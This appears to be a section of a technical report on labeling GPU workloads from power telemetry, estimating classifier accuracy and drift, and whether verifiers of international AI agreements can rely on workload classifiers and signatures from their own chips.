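Switching to broad classes keeps all 3,430 labeled jobs but leaves two of the three classes empty. If the developer filled those two only with runs from the new cluster, every V100 window would be labeled training, and the classifier could score well just by recognizing the chip. The developer should collect some runs of each class on each chip, or leave the V100 data out.

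Broad labels also discard information, since a run labeled only "training" can't be relabeled "training ResNet-50" without other records. It is safer to store each run's program, network, activity, batch size, number format and software version, and derive the label from those. Changing the classes later then takes a few lines of code and no new runs.

Even a broad class such as training needs a precise definition. Kimpson counts a five-second window as training only if it contains at least one complete optimizer step, and excludes windows with only part of a step from the detection rates. Giving every window the label of its whole run takes less work, but then a minute of loading data counts as training.

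### Where new labels can come from

| Source | Main cost | Typical error | Private information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running known programs | GPU time and setup | Few wrong labels, but unrepresentative jobs | None from users |
| Program logs and job scripts | Matching records | Missing or uninformative names | Program names, file paths, scripts |
| User declarations | Users' time | Careless or false answers | A stated purpose |
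| Expert review of similar jobs | Experts' time | Groups that don't match job types | Telemetry, sometimes project details |

Re-running known programs gives the most reliable labels. Tang and colleagues labeled the MIT jobs this way and offer the programs for download, so another site could repeat the runs. But no site can re-run every program its users run. Jain and colleagues say that the scale and variety of modern workloads already make it hard to profile programs on each cluster.

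Labeling jobs from logs requires no extra GPU time. In *Analysis of XDMoD/SUPReMM Data Using Machine Learning Techniques*, Gallo, White and colleagues (2015) used Lariat, which records the program each job starts and was later replaced by XALT. They matched the program paths of 1.68 million jobs on Stampede, a supercomputer in Texas, against a list of 121 well-known scientific applications.

Matching recorded paths against the list gave labels for 58% of the jobs. Another 14% had a recorded path that matched nothing on the list, often because users had compiled their own program and called it something like "a.out". The remaining 28% had no record, mostly because users hadn't started the program with the standard launcher.

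Gallo and colleagues then tried to label the remaining jobs with a classifier, a support vector machine trained on measurements of processor, memory, disk and network use. It was 97% accurate on labeled jobs from 20 applications, but it reached 80% confidence on at most about a fifth of the unlabeled jobs. Even if all those labels were right, the logs and the classifier together would cover only about two-thirds of the jobs.

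Most of the jobs without labels were custom programs, unlike the labeled jobs. Testing a classifier only on jobs labeled from logs can therefore make it look much better than it would be on the whole cluster.

For AI jobs, program names are even less informative. Weakley and colleagues found 645 distinct applications in XALT records from Indiana University's clusters, but Python programs accounted for more than 99% of the AI applications' running time. The name "python" doesn't identify the network or distinguish training from inference, so the team had a panel of experts read project descriptions to decide which applications belonged to AI work. This can separate AI from non-AI work, but it can't reliably separate training from inference, because a project that trains a model usually runs inference with it too.

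Vague labels also reduce accuracy. When Gallo and colleagues sorted applications into 12 broad groups, "Python" had the lowest accuracy, at 66%. This may be because the group mixed many kinds of work. Gallo and colleagues attribute the low-accuracy groups to a lack of examples, but that seems less likely for Python, which had 2,041 jobs, because "Matlab" reached 91% accuracy with only 125.

Job scripts contain more detail. *Classification of HPC Job Power Consumption Using a Rich Feature Set* describes how to extract the main software, the loaded modules and the Conda environment (a named set of software packages) from each script. A model using these features predicted with 89% accuracy whether jobs would draw high or low power, on 1.5 million jobs over nine months. That figure is for predicting power, not labeling workloads, but scripts could still help with labeling. A job that starts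 vLLM, for example, is probably inference.

Some records are accurate but don't measure what the classifier is meant to predict. Gallo and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell successful jobs from failed ones, using each job's exit code as the label. The classifiers fitted the training data well but did poorly on new jobs. An exit code usually reflects the last command in a script, so a job that finishes its calculation can still get a failure code if a cleanup command fails.

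The developer also has to attach each label to the right telemetry. Weakley and colleagues found that different nodes reuse the same process numbers, so they added the start time and the card's serial number to each record. Their database also cuts off any entry longer than 65,535 characters. This has affected few jobs so far, but the risk is greatest for long jobs on many GPUs, the jobs a regulator would probably care about most.

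Users could label their own jobs by stating on a submission form whether each one is training, inference or something else. This takes little effort and can produce detailed labels. None of the studies described here measures how often users answer correctly, so a developer would need to check a random sample against scripts or by re-running jobs. The labels are less reliable when users have a reason to misreport.

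### Labeling by power pattern on Summit

Summit, a V100 supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had no labels for its jobs' power patterns. Karimi, Sattar and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads*, created them by grouping similar jobs. *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads*, which Karimi and colleagues presented that July, gives the steps in detail:

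1. Average each node's power over ten-second intervals, then over all the nodes in the job.
2. Divide the job into four equal parts and calculate 186 features, such as mean power and the number of rises between 50 and 100 W.
3. Use a neural network to compress these into 10 features.
4. Find dense groups of jobs with DBSCAN, an algorithm that leaves isolated points ungrouped.
5. Have a person inspect the groups and keep the consistent ones.

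The team started with about 200,000 jobs from 2021 and ended with 119 classes containing about 60,000. The other 70% were isolated or fell in groups that had fewer than 50 jobs or mixed patterns. A classifier trained on the 119 classes was 86% accurate on held-out jobs. It used the same 10 features that had defined the groups, so its accuracy measures how well it reproduces the grouping, not how well it identifies what users were doing.

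The classes describe power use, which is what Summit's operators wanted, but they don't correspond to job types. Most machine-learning jobs and most aerodynamics jobs were in the same category, intensive computing at high power, so an expert who looked only at power plots couldn't safely label that category "AI".

The labels would not transfer well either, because the features count swings in fixed ranges of watts. On a cluster with more powerful nodes, the same program's swings would fall into different ranges, and the team would have to rebuild the classes. Grouping jobs is more useful for reducing expert work. An expert can identify a few jobs from each group with the help of scripts, then examine more from any group that turns out to be mixed.

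### Privacy

Labels can reveal more than the telemetry does. A file path, script or project description may include the name of a person, an unreleased product or a medical dataset.

The MIT group removed or anonymized identifying information before publishing its logs. That protects users but makes it harder for outsiders to work out what the unlabeled jobs were. An operator could instead assign labels on site and share only the telemetry, a broad label and a random run number. Outsiders would then have to trust the labeling or send someone to check a sample. The organizers of a workload analysis session at the supercomputing conference SC25 (2025) list data sharing, privacy and adaptation between sites among the field's open questions.

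### How many runs are enough?

The answer depends on how precisely the developer wants to know the accuracy. If a classifier has true accuracy *p*, the number of independent test runs needed to estimate it within a margin *e*, at 95% confidence, is about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*².

For 90% accuracy and a margin of two percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 864 runs. Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs in about 117 GPU-hours, or five GPU-minutes each. At that rate, 864 runs take 72 GPU-hours, or nine hours on a server with eight GPUs.

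| What the developer wants to know, if accuracy is near 90% | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy within 5 points | 138 | 12 |
| Overall accuracy within 2 points | 864 | 72 |
| Overall accuracy within 1 point | 3,457 | 288 |
| Accuracy on each of 3 broad classes within 5 points | 414 | 35 |
| Accuracy on each of the 26 MIT classes within 5 points | 3,588 | 299 |

These are only the test runs, and training requires additional runs. GPU time is unlikely to be the main obstacle, at least for short runs. The staff time needed to get dozens of programs working on a new system is probably a bigger one.

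Windows from one run don't count separately, because the classifier tends to get most of them right or most of them wrong. Let *k* be the number of windows per run and *r* the correlation between errors in the same run. Then each run is worth

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

independent windows. With 19 windows per run, as in Rahman and Tajdari's data, and an *r* of 0.9, a run would be worth only 1.1 independent windows. A developer who tested 864 windows from 46 runs would have a margin of about eight points, not two.

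Separate runs can also be related. A developer learns little about other programs, cards or days from twenty runs of one script on one card in one afternoon. To estimate accuracy on unfamiliar programs, the developer should use the number of programs as the sample size instead of the number of runs. With ninety programs and 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about six points, no matter how often each program runs.

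Rare classes need their own quota in the test set. The graph network PNA accounts for 27 of the 3,430 labeled MIT jobs, so a test set of 864 runs in the same proportions would have about seven PNA runs. If the classifier got six of the seven right, its true accuracy on PNA could be anywhere from 42% to nearly 100%. Setting a large enough quota for each class narrows this range, but the test set then no longer matches the cluster's mix of jobs, so the developer has to weight each class's accuracy by its share of the cluster's jobs to estimate overall accuracy.

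Measuring the false-positive rate can require far more data. In the earlier example, where 1% of windows were training, 97% precision required a false-positive rate of about 0.03%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a developer would need about 10,000 independent runs of other work with no false alarms. At five GPU-minutes each, those runs would take 833 GPU-hours, so it makes more sense to use ordinary jobs that logs or scripts reliably show were not training.

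### From old classifier to new

A developer can avoid unnecessary retraining by working in this order:

1. Record telemetry in the same format on both clusters.
2. Run the same programs on the old and new chips.
3. Reserve some programs, cards and days for testing.
4. Test the old classifier unchanged.
5. Reset its threshold with data from the new cluster.
6. Retrain if the threshold isn't enough.

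A shared format means the same units, reading interval and definition of power. If one monitor reads power every 100 milliseconds and another every second, the developer should keep every tenth reading from the faster monitor when the slower one takes single samples, or average each group of ten when it reports averages. The developer should also record the GPU model, power limit, driver version and sensor option for each run.

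Paired runs, which use the same script, batch size and number format on both chips, show the effect of the chip alone. They also give a more precise estimate of the change in accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right on 95 of 100 runs on the old chip, and on the new chip it gets the same five wrong plus ten more. Its accuracy has dropped by 10 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. If the 100 runs on each chip were unrelated, the same scores would give a margin of about 8 points. The developer should then add some runs with the larger batches and newer number formats that users are likely to choose on the new chip.

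The reserved data should include permitted work as well as training. Kimpson built a detector that learns only from permitted work and flags anything that differs from it. When Kimpson left prefill out of the data, the detector flagged every prefill window, which a test on training jobs alone would have missed. The reserved data should also span several days, because a detector that used one day's data as its reference flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

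Testing the old classifier unchanged on the new cluster gives a starting point and shows whether a new threshold could be enough. Suppose that on the old chip, training windows score between 0.5 and 0.7 and other windows score between 0.2 and 0.4. On the new chip, all scores rise by 0.3. The old threshold of 0.45 now labels every window as training, but a threshold of 0.75 separates the two groups. If the groups' scores overlap heavily on the new chip, no threshold will separate them well.

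Choosing a good new threshold requires a varied sample from the new cluster. Kimpson set each threshold so that about 95% of windows in a calibration set of permitted work would fall below it. The set came from only two runs, and the detector's threshold varied from 0.545 to 0.641 when they were resampled.

A separate classifier, which learned from labeled training runs, gave 98.8% of the calibration windows a score of exactly zero, so its threshold was zero. Once its first stage had identified a window as AI work, a vote from one of the second stage's 500 trees was enough to raise a flag.

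A bad threshold can also make a detector fail silently. In one test, Kimpson fitted the detector only to decoding but set its threshold using both decoding and idle time. The unfamiliar idle windows scored high, which pushed the threshold above the scores of nearly all training windows. The detector then flagged 0.17% of ordinary training windows, compared with 100% when its data was complete, and raised no alarms on permitted work. Running a known training job after every update would expose this failure.

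If a new threshold isn't enough, the developer can retrain the classifier from scratch or fine-tune it, which means adjusting its existing parameters with new data. Fine-tuning suits neural networks and may help when labeled runs are scarce. A standard random forest has no real equivalent, so the developer would normally refit it on the old and new data together.

*Enhancing Cluster Scheduling in HPC* (2025) provides some evidence on whether to extend an existing neural network or retrain it fully. About two weeks into its scheduling simulation, the extended network was 96.5% accurate and the fully retrained one 98.0%. Scheduling is a different task, but full retraining is a sensible default for workload classifiers too, because they are small and most of the work is in labeling, which both methods need. Starting again also makes more sense when the classes change completely.

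When old and new data train the same classifier, the larger set can dominate. With 983 runs from old chips and 200 from the new one, the new runs are only 17% of the data. Giving each new run a weight of 4.9 makes the two sets count equally, but also makes the classifier more sensitive to quirks in those 200 runs. The developer can try several weights, compare them on new-cluster runs kept out of training, and save the reserved test data for one final evaluation.

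### Keeping the classifier accurate

Retraining once is not enough because the jobs keep changing. Karimi and colleagues trained classifiers on part of Summit's 2021 data and tested them on later jobs. The table shows the percentage of jobs from known classes that the classifiers labeled correctly.

| Months of training data | Known classes | Next week | Next month | Next three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
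| 1 | 52 | 76 | 71 | 66 |
| 3 | 80 | 79 | 81 | 66 |
| 6 | 96 | 90 | 82 | 64 |
| 9 | 96 | 87 | 92 | 49 |
| 11 | 118 | 76 | 58 | No data |

Accuracy over three months never exceeded 66%, even though the jobs belonged to classes the classifiers had learned. More training data didn't reliably help. The figures average different numbers of tests, and the 49% can come from only one test, because only one nine-month training period leaves three months of the year for testing. The classifiers also sorted jobs into 52 to 118 narrow power patterns, so a classifier with two broad classes would probably lose accuracy more slowly.

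Karimi and colleagues also built a classifier that can reject unfamiliar jobs. It measures the distance from each new job to the center of every known class, and calls the job unknown if the nearest center is too far away. When they tested it on later jobs from classes missing from its training data, it was 82% to 91% accurate. But those jobs all came from the clean groups the experts had kept, so the test didn't include the 70% of jobs that fit no such group, which a live system would also receive.

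Every three or four months, the team's system groups the jobs it has classified as unknown. The team adds a class and retrains the classifiers only if a large new group appears and an expert approves it. The table suggests that this rule can miss times when retraining is needed, since accuracy on known classes can fall without any new class appearing. Retraining on a fixed schedule would be safer.

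Unlabeled telemetry can give an earlier warning. A developer can compare each feature's distribution this month with its distribution in the training data, or train a second classifier to tell old windows from new ones. If that classifier does no better than chance on held-out runs, it has detected no difference between the two sets.

However, statistical significance is a poor trigger for an alarm. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 100,000 windows in each set, a gap of 0.6 percentage points is significant, but one busy user could cause it. The developer should compare the gap with normal week-to-week variation. Even a large gap may be harmless if, for example, users run more of the same jobs at the start of a semester. And if readings that used to come from one kind of job now come from another, the distributions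 may not change at all.

The classifier's average confidence gives a rough estimate of its accuracy, and equals its expected accuracy if its probabilities are reliable. For example, if it labels 800 windows with 95% confidence and 200 with 60%, about 88% of the labels should be right. Confidence was informative on Stampede, where more than 85% of the known test jobs had a confidence of at least 90%, while few of the unlabeled jobs reached 80%.

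But neural networks and random forests can both assign wrong labels with high confidence on a new chip, as in the earlier examples. High average confidence is therefore weak evidence that a classifier still works after a hardware change, though a sudden drop in confidence is a good reason to investigate.

A regular audit with real labels avoids these problems. Each month, the developer could pick 35 jobs at random and identify them from their scripts, by asking users or by re-running them. At 90% accuracy, this sample would give a margin of error of about 10 points, enough to notice a decline as large as Summit's. Measuring accuracy within 3 points would take about 384 jobs. The developer can also look for new classes among the jobs classified with the lowest confidence, but should keep these out of the accuracy estimate because they are harder than average.

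## Can an outside verifier rely on a classifier trained on its own chips?

An outside verifier can't yet rely only on a classifier trained on its own chips. A classifier trained on many GPU models recognizes programs it was trained on when they run on other NVIDIA chips. But no published study appears to have tested one on the cluster and programs of an operator, meaning the company or government that runs the chips being checked. The main alternative is to record permitted work on the operator's chips. This avoids the need to transfer a classifier between chips, but the verifier needs much more access.

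Limits on AI training are hard to agree on if nobody can check them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores how the US and China could check each other's AI commitments. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and four include devices that monitor chips from outside. Reliable automatic checks would let permitted work continue with fewer inspectors. If the checks leave doubt, the last resort is to cut the power. A classifier that transfers badly could therefore miss training or cause lawful work to be shut down.

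The policy paper *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates workload classification "currently deployable" where the operator cooperates, citing 95% accuracy for classifiers trained on datasets such as MIT's. But every labeled job in the MIT data trained a neural network on V100 GPUs, so accuracy on those jobs doesn't show whether a classifier can tell training from inference, or whether it works on current chips.

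### Three arrangements

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to set up a check, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds a third.

| | Classifier from the verifier's chips | Signatures from the operator's chips | Signatures from the verifier's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier records | Labeled training and other work | Permitted work | Declared work |
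| What must transfer | The boundary between job types, to new chips, programs and software | Each job's signature, to later days and other cards | Each job's signature, to the operator's chips and to later days |
| What the operator must allow | Monitoring | Monitoring, and access to code during recording | Monitoring, and copies of its programs |

Scher and Thiergart describe training a classifier on the verifier's own chips as the default approach, but they doubt that it would work. The operator may use different model designs and software, or even chips of its own design that the verifier can't buy.

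Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors instead read the operator's code while its common permitted jobs run, and record each job's signature in power, network traffic or similar measurements. Later, the verifier checks whether readings from the chips still match an approved signature. Inspectors look at the code again only if the readings don't match or the operator introduces a new kind of job. They think this could be ready in less than two years.

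The recordings don't have to expose sensitive data, because a model should produce much the same signature whether it is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity. The inspectors would still see valuable code, so they might have to live on site with restricted communications.

Scher and Thiergart leave open how finely to define a job. For example, they don't know whether a model served on 128 H100s has the same signature as one served on 16. Batch size and prompt length affect power, which suggests that one recording per model won't be enough. Scher and Thiergart also suggest applying the classifier to other data centers, which would again raise the question of whether it transfers.

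Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier confirm a declared job by re-running parts of it, then count the chip-hours whose readings match the job's expected signature. The verifier would learn that signature by running the job on "sufficiently similar hardware" in a secure cluster. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much computation could be hidden in a power trace. Kimpson says this limit becomes much tighter once the verifier can re-run declared work.

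Buying the same GPU model as the operator doesn't guarantee that the verifier will see the same signatures. Individual cards differ, and Baker and colleagues warn that someone could have secretly modified the hardware. The verifier could ask the operator to convert its programs to run on chips the verifier trusts. That would help check the programs' results, but a different chip would produce a different signature. Software that imitates the operator's chip exactly would need about 10,000 times as much computation, according to an expert Baker and colleagues interviewed. No one seems to have published a test of whether signatures from one set of chips still work on another.

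### Kimpson's one-class check

Kimpson tested signatures recorded on the monitored chip itself, using 23.4 hours of current measurements from one H200. Every AI job used the same small language model, with 168 million parameters. The declared work was decoding, prefill and idle time.

Kimpson's one-class model, which learns only from declared work, was an isolation forest of 500 trees. Each tree splits the recorded windows at random values of random features, and an unusual window tends to end up alone after only a few splits. The score is

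2^(−*h*/*c*),

where *h* is the average number of splits it takes to isolate a window. The constant *c* is the number expected for typical data, about 10.2 with the software's default settings. Kimpson's threshold was 0.629, so the check flagged windows that the trees isolated in fewer than about 6.9 splits.

| Work | Did the model learn from this kind of work? | Windows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding on a new day | Yes | 0.6% |
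| Idle time on a new day | Yes | 0.1% |
| Prefill, same recording | Yes | 0.6% |
| Prefill | No | 100% |
| Ordinary training | No | 100% |
| Non-AI programs | No | 100% |

The check detects undeclared work, whether or not it is training. It flagged non-AI programs as readily as training, and it flagged a run that did the calculations of training but discarded every update. If an honest operator forgot to declare a program, the check would raise an alarm whenever that program ran. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

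The false-positive rate for decoding is based on only two flagged windows out of 340. Across all five decoding runs, recorded on four days, the check flagged five of 850 windows, each the first in its run. Each run lasted about 14 minutes, so a server that restarted its model every minute might have about 8% of its windows flagged.

The check was less consistent on idle time, flagging 9% of idle windows on the day whose recordings set the threshold and 0.1% the day before. Scores for declared and undeclared work also overlapped slightly. Declared windows scored from 0.39 to 0.68, while training and non-AI windows scored from 0.66 to 0.71.

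Kimpson's continuous monitor raised an alarm only when the check flagged three of five successive windows. It caught all 188 training episodes that counted toward the test, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was decoding for only half an hour of that time and idle for the rest. No false alarms occurred during decoding, but half an hour is too short to rule out a true rate as high as six an hour.

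Even a low false-alarm rate produces many alarms on a large cluster. If 10,000 idle GPUs each behaved like Kimpson's, they would produce about 1,200 false alarms an hour. A verifier looking for large training runs could ignore isolated alarms, since such a run should affect many GPUs at once, but data from Kimpson's single GPU can't be used to test how well that would work.

### What the operator and verifier pay

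A verifier that records on the monitored chips doesn't need to transfer a classifier between GPU models, but the signature must still hold from day to day. References recorded on a single day did poorly on other days, so the recordings have to span several sessions. On a large cluster, the verifier would also have to record every card or show that recordings from a sample of cards fit the rest.

Inspectors have to witness the reference recordings. If those recordings include training, the monitor learns to accept it, and Kimpson found that the monitor could then miss training without raising any alarm on declared work.

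The reference must also include every declared workload. Suppose an operator serves ten models, each in three number formats and at four levels of demand. That makes 120 combinations, and recording each for 15 minutes in each of three sessions would take 90 GPU-hours. This is little GPU time, but inspectors would have to confirm what ran in all 360 recordings and return whenever the operator added a model.

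A longer list of permitted work probably also makes the check less sensitive, because other jobs look less unusual against a more varied reference. The margin was already narrow with one small model, and Kimpson didn't test how accuracy changes as the list grows.

A labeled classifier can raise fewer alarms over undeclared but harmless work than a one-class monitor. Kimpson trained one on the same H200 with examples of training, inference and non-AI programs. It raised no alarms during 57 minutes of non-AI work, while the one-class monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of that time. A regulator that wanted to restrict only training might therefore prefer the labeled classifier.

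### Can one classifier serve every site?

Rahman and Tajdari argue that a regulator could train a single classifier on many kinds of GPU and use it at any site, even on GPU models missing from its training data. Their near-perfect leave-one-GPU-out scores are the best evidence for this view. Operators would accept this approach much more easily, since inspectors wouldn't need to read code or keep a list of every permitted program.

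However, those scores mostly come from familiar programs on an unfamiliar chip, whereas a new operator would run its own programs. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their data lacks several common kinds of work, including inference for many users at once and large data-processing jobs.

A classifier can mislabel an unfamiliar program even if the chip never changes. Kimpson trained a classifier on 300 separate labeled recordings from the same H200 and probe, none of which included declared prefill. That classifier labeled every prefill window as training. A classifier whose training data included prefill mislabeled only 4% of those windows, but it had been trained on them. Collecting data from more GPU models wouldn't fix this unless the data also included the missing kinds of work.

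The verifier also has to trust the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that software under the operator's control reads NVML telemetry, and Rahman and Tajdari agree that their method needs protected hardware to guarantee that the readings are genuine. The evidence of transfer across nine GPU models therefore applies to readings that a verifier can't yet trust. A verifier could more easily trust its own probe for measuring electrical current, but Gargiulo and Kulp tested theirs on one H200 and say its performance on other hardware "remains to be established".

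An NVML classifier also can't monitor chips from makers other than NVIDIA. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power. Its illustrative log includes NVIDIA's H100 and GB200, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium2. A company with such a mixture could do its training on the Google and Amazon chips, where the classifier couldn't detect it.

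Rahman and Tajdari also did not test training spread over more than one computer. They expect it to remain distinctive because the GPUs must exchange so much data, and a simulation by Kimpson and colleagues supports this. Their detector looks for the cycle of calculation and communication that repeats about once a second in the power draw of a whole data center. It needs no labeled examples from the operator's chips. When the simulated operator did not try to hide training, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate.

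That result doesn't show that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would work on a large cluster. The simulated detector needs at least two power readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Rahman and Tajdari take one reading a second, which is too slow to follow the cycle. Other workloads with a similar rhythm also trigger the simulated detector.

The evidence supports using a pooled classifier to screen NVIDIA servers for familiar kinds of training, but not without testing it at the site.

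### An acceptance test

A verifier could require the following test on the operator's own chips before relying on a classifier or a set of signatures. The verifier should fix the features, threshold and alarm rule before the test, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

1. **Run known training.** Use programs absent from the classifier's training data, on several cards and days. Include training across many computers if the cluster can do it. Some jobs should be light enough to resemble permitted work, because Kimpson found that a faulty monitor can still catch obvious training.
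2. **Run each kind of permitted work.** Include prefill, inference for many users and non-AI programs, and report a false-positive rate for each. An average can hide a complete failure on one of them, as it did for prefill in one of the published classifiers.
3. **Monitor permitted work for a long period.** If there are no false alarms in *T* GPU-hours, the true rate is below about 3/*T* per GPU-hour, with 95% confidence.
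4. **Repeat a short version after each major change.** New chips, drivers, serving software or kinds of work should all trigger a new test.

The verifier has to set the pass marks according to how many missed training runs and false alarms it can tolerate. Testing 59 varied training runs without a miss would show that the classifier catches at least 95% of similar runs. Showing a false alarm rate below one per 1,000 GPU-hours takes 3,000 GPU-hours without an alarm, or 30 hours on 100 GPUs. At that limit, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs could still produce ten false alarms an hour, so a large site may need a stricter limit or a rule that combines alarms from many GPUs.

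The test itself requires access to the operator's chips and some way to confirm what is running on them, so a classifier trained elsewhere could reduce the number of inspections but can't remove the need for them. If the classifier fails the test, the verifier can retrain it with recordings from the site and test it again on new runs, but the verifier would then no longer be relying only on its own chips.
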